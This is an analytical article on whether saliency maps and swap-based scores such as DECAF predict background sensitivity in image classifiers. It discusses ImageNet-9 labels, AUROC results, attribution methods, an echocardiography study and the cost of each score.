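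The choice of patches can carry information even if every selected patch lies on the object. Suppose the first stage selects an insect's head when it recognises a leaf background and the insect's wings when it recognises a road. The second stage could learn that a picture containing only a head usually has a leaf background, and so use the background without receiving any leaf pixels. Earlier work had found that a selector trained only to help classification can encode the class in which patches it selects.

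Aniraj and colleagues reduce this risk by training the first stage to select coherent parts that represent the same thing in different images. When they dropped this requirement and used a single part, accuracy on the new bird backgrounds fell from 86.1% to 80.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the choice of patches carried hidden information or because the selected patches contained more background.

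ImageNet-9 could separate the effect of which patches iFAM selects from the effect of background inside those patches, because Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand show the same object in the same place on different backgrounds. One could run the second stage on both images with the patch positions that iFAM selects for the Mixed-Same image. If all the selected patches lie entirely inside the object, the second stage receives identical input and its output can't change. Any change that appears only when iFAM makes a new selection for the Mixed-Rand image must then come from the choice of patches. If the output changes even with the selection fixed, some of the selected patches contain background.

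## Can a map tell which images will fail?

Saliency maps contain some information about which images a network will get wrong when the background changes. The main evidence is an August 2026 study by Lei You, which tested six attribution methods on single ImageNet-9 images. Together, the six methods predicted three kinds of background sensitivity better than chance, but less well than scores based on actual background swaps. The study used the sum of each map's scores on the background rather than the background share, which divides that sum by the map's total, so the result may partly reflect how confident the network was.

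### The networks and the labels

The study covers 72 networks, including 24 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from public libraries. The other 48 come from training six architectures on each of four image sets (Original, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and Only-FG), with two random seeds per combination. The different training sets make the networks differ widely in how they use backgrounds.

The image-level test used 32 of the networks and 768 objects. Each pair of a network and an object is one case, for a total of 24,576. The score is always the probability of the object's true broad class. Three labels describe what the network did in each case.

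| Label | Images compared | A case is positive if |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand | the network is right on Mixed-Same, and the swap changes its prediction or lowers the true-class probability by at least 0.20 |
| Class switch | Mixed-Same and Mixed-Next | the prediction changes from the object's class to the new background's class |
| Hidden sensitivity | Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, then other background changes | the swap shifts the true-class probability by less than 0.02, but another change alters the prediction or shifts the probability by at least 0.20 |

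The other background changes are blur, noise, pixelation, a colour shift and shuffled patches, each at two strengths. Any one of these ten changes is enough to make a case positive. Shuffled patches could disturb a network just by looking strange, so hidden sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses leaves as a clue to insects.

### Revealing two images step by step

The study also introduces its own method, DECAF, which follows the effect of a swap while the two images gradually appear. It starts by averaging the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of one object and blurring the result. It then turns this blurred picture into each of the two composites through nine stages, counting the start. At each stage t, the network processes both pictures, and the method records the difference in score:

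$$r(t) = q(x^{\text{same}}(t)) - q(x^{\text{rand}}(t))$$

The difference starts at zero, because the two pictures are still identical, and at the last stage it equals the swap effect. DECAF sorts the earlier differences by comparing them with this final one. If the final difference has a magnitude of at least 0.02, earlier differences with the same sign count as evidence and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If its magnitude is smaller, all the differences count as fragility.

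The method then averages the absolute differences over the stages, giving the first and last stages half weight. Here is an invented example with five stages.

| Object | r at the five stages | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect A | 0, −0.08, 0.12, 0.24, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Insect B | 0, 0.20, 0.28, 0.16, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

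Both insects have the same total response. But the swap lowers insect A's probability by 0.40 and leaves insect B's unchanged, even though the network reacted to B's background while the picture was still blurred.

These scores depend on how the study presents the images. When it revealed them patch by patch instead of blending the whole picture, the total response rose by nearly 80% and fragility more than quadrupled, while evidence barely changed. The two procedures ranked the networks very differently by total response, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for swaps from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand. The correlation was 0.86 for evidence and 0.69 for fragility. A high fragility score therefore partly reflects the chosen procedure.

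### Scores based on the swap

The study evaluates each score by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the published values for two of the labels. The swap effect is an absolute value.

| Score | Reliance | Hidden sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Swap effect | 0.960 | 0.316 |
| Total response | 0.900 | 0.433 |
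| Evidence | 0.930 | – |
| Fragility | – | 0.878 |
| SmoothGrad map | – | 0.635 |

The swap effect predicts reliance best, partly because it and the reliance label are calculated from the network's outputs on the same two images. Its score is still below 1, probably because it ignores whether the true-class probability rises or falls. If a random background raises that probability by 0.30, the swap effect is large but the case is normally negative. A tiny drop can also change the prediction and make the case positive.

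A harder test would use one random background to calculate the swap effect and another to determine the label. The study did something similar with FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures with removable parts. The rank correlation between the score and the measured effects was 0.913 when the test removed parts in the same way as the score did, but fell to 0.324 (0.406 with DECAF's nine stages) when the test replaced the parts in other ways. One swap may likewise predict results on other backgrounds much less well than one would expect from the 0.960.

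Fragility has a built-in advantage on the hidden sensitivity test. The paper describes this test as a ranking of cases with a swap effect below 0.02. Fragility equals total response in those cases, so the two should have the same AUROC, but the published values are 0.878 for fragility and 0.433 for total response. The calculation therefore seems to have included all the other cases as negatives, and fragility is zero in those by definition.

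The published figures set limits on how much this matters. Let p be the proportion of negative cases with a swap effect below 0.02, and a the AUROC of fragility among cases with such small effects. Fragility ranks every positive case above all the negative cases with larger effects, so

$$0.878 = (1-p) + p\,a$$

The AUROC of total response includes the same term p·a, so p·a can't exceed 0.433 and p is at most 0.555. The swap effect can rank a positive case above a negative one only if the negative case also has a small effect, so p is at least 0.316. These limits put a between 0.61 and 0.78. Fragility does find hidden sensitivity among cases that look alike after the swap, but less reliably than 0.878 suggests.

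The comparison with SmoothGrad is uneven for the same reason. Ranking the cases from smallest swap effect to largest would raise the swap effect's AUROC from 0.316 to 0.684, which is higher than SmoothGrad's 0.635. This ranking requires only knowing which swaps had little effect.

The study also compared cases with nearly equal total responses but different labels. In 8,289 matched pairs, 96.4% of the time the largest of evidence, contradiction and fragility corresponded to a behaviour that the network showed. The figure for total response was 35.0%, about the same as guessing, because a single number can't indicate which of three behaviours to expect. Part of DECAF's success is again built in, since evidence is always zero in cases of hidden sensitivity. When the study grouped all cases by total response, the mean within-group AUROC over the three labels was 0.677 for DECAF and 0.517 for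 total response.

### Six attribution methods together

The six attribution methods are Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, RISE and BlurIG, a relative of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image. For each map, the study added up the absolute scores in the region where the two composites differ, which is essentially the background. It then trained a small model to predict the labels from the six sums. To check whether the result holds for new kinds of network, the study trained this model on all architecture families except one and tested it on the family left out.

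| Information used | Average AUROC over the three labels |
|---|---|
| Six saliency maps | 0.737 |
| DECAF (swap effect, evidence, contradiction, fragility) | 0.862 |
| Simpler statistics from the same gradual reveal | 0.867 |
| DECAF and the six maps | 0.918 |
| Simpler statistics and the six maps | 0.921 |

The maps predict which images will fail much better than chance, even on unfamiliar architectures. They also improve the predictions when added to DECAF, so they contain some information that the swap-based scores lack. Sorting into three components, as DECAF does, had no advantage here over simpler statistics, such as the total response and how often the difference changed sign.

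The gap between 0.737 and 0.862 is a poor measure of how good the maps are as explanations. DECAF's inputs include the swap effect, which helps define two of the three labels, while using the maps means predicting the outcome of a swap without measuring it.

The average also doesn't show how well the maps did on each label. An average of 0.737 could come from about 0.74 on all three, or from 0.90 on class switches and about 0.66 on the other two. The paper's text gives only one separate result for an attribution method, SmoothGrad's 0.635 on hidden sensitivity. Reliance is the most relevant label for someone looking at the map of an insect on a leaf, and the average doesn't show how well any of the six maps predicts it.

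Even with a high AUROC, that person wouldn't know where to draw the line. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for molecules, points out that a perfect AUROC guarantees that some threshold separates the two groups, but that this threshold is harder to find when the right answers are unknown. A map score of 0.3 might be alarming for one network and ordinary for another.

### Why a sum can succeed where a share fails

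Adding up the absolute scores on the background gives the amount of attribution there, while the background share gives that amount as a fraction of the image's total. The two measures can rank photographs in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| Photograph | Probability of "insect" | Score on the insect | Score on the background | Background share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 75% |
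| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |

The sum singles out photograph 2, and the share singles out photograph 1.

Confidence can cause this kind of reversal. The derivative of a class probability P contains the factor P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.50 and about 0.01 at P = 0.99. If the derivatives of the class scores are the same, Input×Gradient scores are about 25 times larger for the uncertain prediction. Uncertain predictions are also easier to change, so the summed map score could predict failures fairly well even if the scores were on the wrong parts of the image. The background share cancels this factor, so it might predict failures less well than the sum, or better if the factor mostly adds noise.

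SmoothGrad's results fit this explanation. In a separate test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the study divided each image into 16 patches and compared each method's ranking of the patches with the effect of deleting them one at a time. The rank correlation was −0.015 for SmoothGrad, 0.098 for Input×Gradient, 0.179 for RISE and 0.238 for Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's maps therefore gave essentially no information about which patches mattered, yet its summed score predicted hidden sensitivity better than chance. This evidence is indirect, because the two tests used different images and only some of the same kinds of network.

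The published comparison omits an obvious baseline, the network's confidence in its prediction. Confidence is usually measured as the highest softmax probability, which takes a single run of the network. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, used it to separate right from wrong predictions on corrupted, unusual or redrawn ImageNet pictures. The average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for three networks. Their own method, which also measures how typical an image's internal features are for the predicted class, improved this by less than 0.01.

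Those figures aren't directly comparable with the maps' 0.737, because predicting whether an answer is wrong now is different from predicting whether a new background would change it. But if confidence alone did as well as the six maps on the ImageNet-9 labels, there would be little reason to think the maps had located the problem.

### Tests of a map's location on single images

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closer to testing the background share. Han and Kim examined networks that use heart ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Doctors expect such a network to use the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. For each video, they calculated what fraction of the map's strongest parts fell inside an expert's outline of the ventricle.

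They then measured how much the network used the ventricle in that video. They filled the outlined region with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound picture, recorded how much the estimate changed, and subtracted the change caused by filling an equally large region elsewhere. The last column shows how well the map's fraction identified the videos in which the network used the ventricle most.

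| Network and patients | Attribution method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Video transformer, adults | Attention-based relevance map | 0.515 |
| Convolutional network, adults | Grad-CAM | 0.666 |
| Convolutional network, children | Grad-CAM | 0.696 |

The transformer's maps were practically useless for predicting which images would fail, although they overlapped with the ventricle 3.55 times as much as random maps did. The convolutional network's maps were moderately informative. Measurement noise explains little of the weak result, since two independent rounds of the replacement experiment agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.90 to 0.98. Each network was paired with only one kind of map, so the comparison doesn't establish that Grad-CAM is the better method.

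The ventricle is the part that the network should use, so this test is like checking whether a map on the insect shows that the network used the insect. The test also uses video, and the network estimates a number instead of predicting a class. Still, it gives reason not to assume that a share would have done better than the sums on ImageNet-9.

Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how well the map matched the object, so that people could look through the worst matches for misleading background features. This use of maps is less demanding because a person inspects the selected images, so it can be useful even if many of them are harmless.

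One could check each selected photograph by calculating its relative foreground sensitivity from true-class probabilities instead of accuracies. For example, if noise on the background lowers the probability of "ship" to 0.30 and noise on the ship lowers it only to 0.70, the result is −0.40, which means the network is more sensitive to the background in that photograph. Correlating this value with the background share across images would show how far to trust the sorting.

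### What each score costs

A forward pass runs the network once on an image, and a backward pass calculates derivatives. The counts below are for one object and use the settings of the ImageNet-9 study, except in the rows for confidence and the plain swap.

| Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 0 | None |
| Swap effect | 2 | 0 | Cut-out object and backgrounds |
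| DECAF | 18 | 0 | Cut-out object and backgrounds |
| Input×Gradient map | 1 | 1 | Access to the network's internals |
| BlurIG map | 12 | 12 | Access to the network's internals |
| Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad map | 16 | 16 | Access to the network's internals |
| Occlusion map | 49 | 0 | None |
| RISE map | 256 | 0 | None |

The swap takes less computing time than every map except perhaps Input×Gradient. It also works on a network that someone can only query over the internet, as long as the network returns probabilities. Most of the work is in preparing the images. A map needs only the original photograph, which helps when someone wants to look at a few pictures quickly.

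The advantage is smaller for anyone calculating a background share, because that also requires a foreground mask. The same mask can cut out the object for a swap, which leaves only the work of finding suitable backgrounds and removing any objects they contain.

Software can now do most of this. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to separate objects from backgrounds, using a few hundred images in which people had marked the object patches. For Waterbirds, 287 images were enough, about 5% of the training set. A second network then filled the holes in the backgrounds. SAM 3, a general segmentation program, can find the objects without any new labels, but it is about 30 times larger than the small network and may work poorly on industrial or scientific images.

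Roder and Schweighofer built this system to train classifiers, and they found that even scrambled pixels often worked well in place of a realistic filling. A badly cut wing or an odd patch of filling matters little over thousands of training images, but when one measures a single swap, it can change the score one is trying to interpret.

Using several backgrounds for each object makes the measurement less dependent on any one scene. Placing an insect on ten random backgrounds and comparing each with one matching background takes 11 forward passes, fewer than the 16 forward and 16 backward passes of the Integrated Gradients map. The ten comparisons also show how often the prediction changes, which is closer to what someone deploying the network needs to know. But adding backgrounds doesn't remove errors in the cut-out, because the same cut-out is used in all ten composites.
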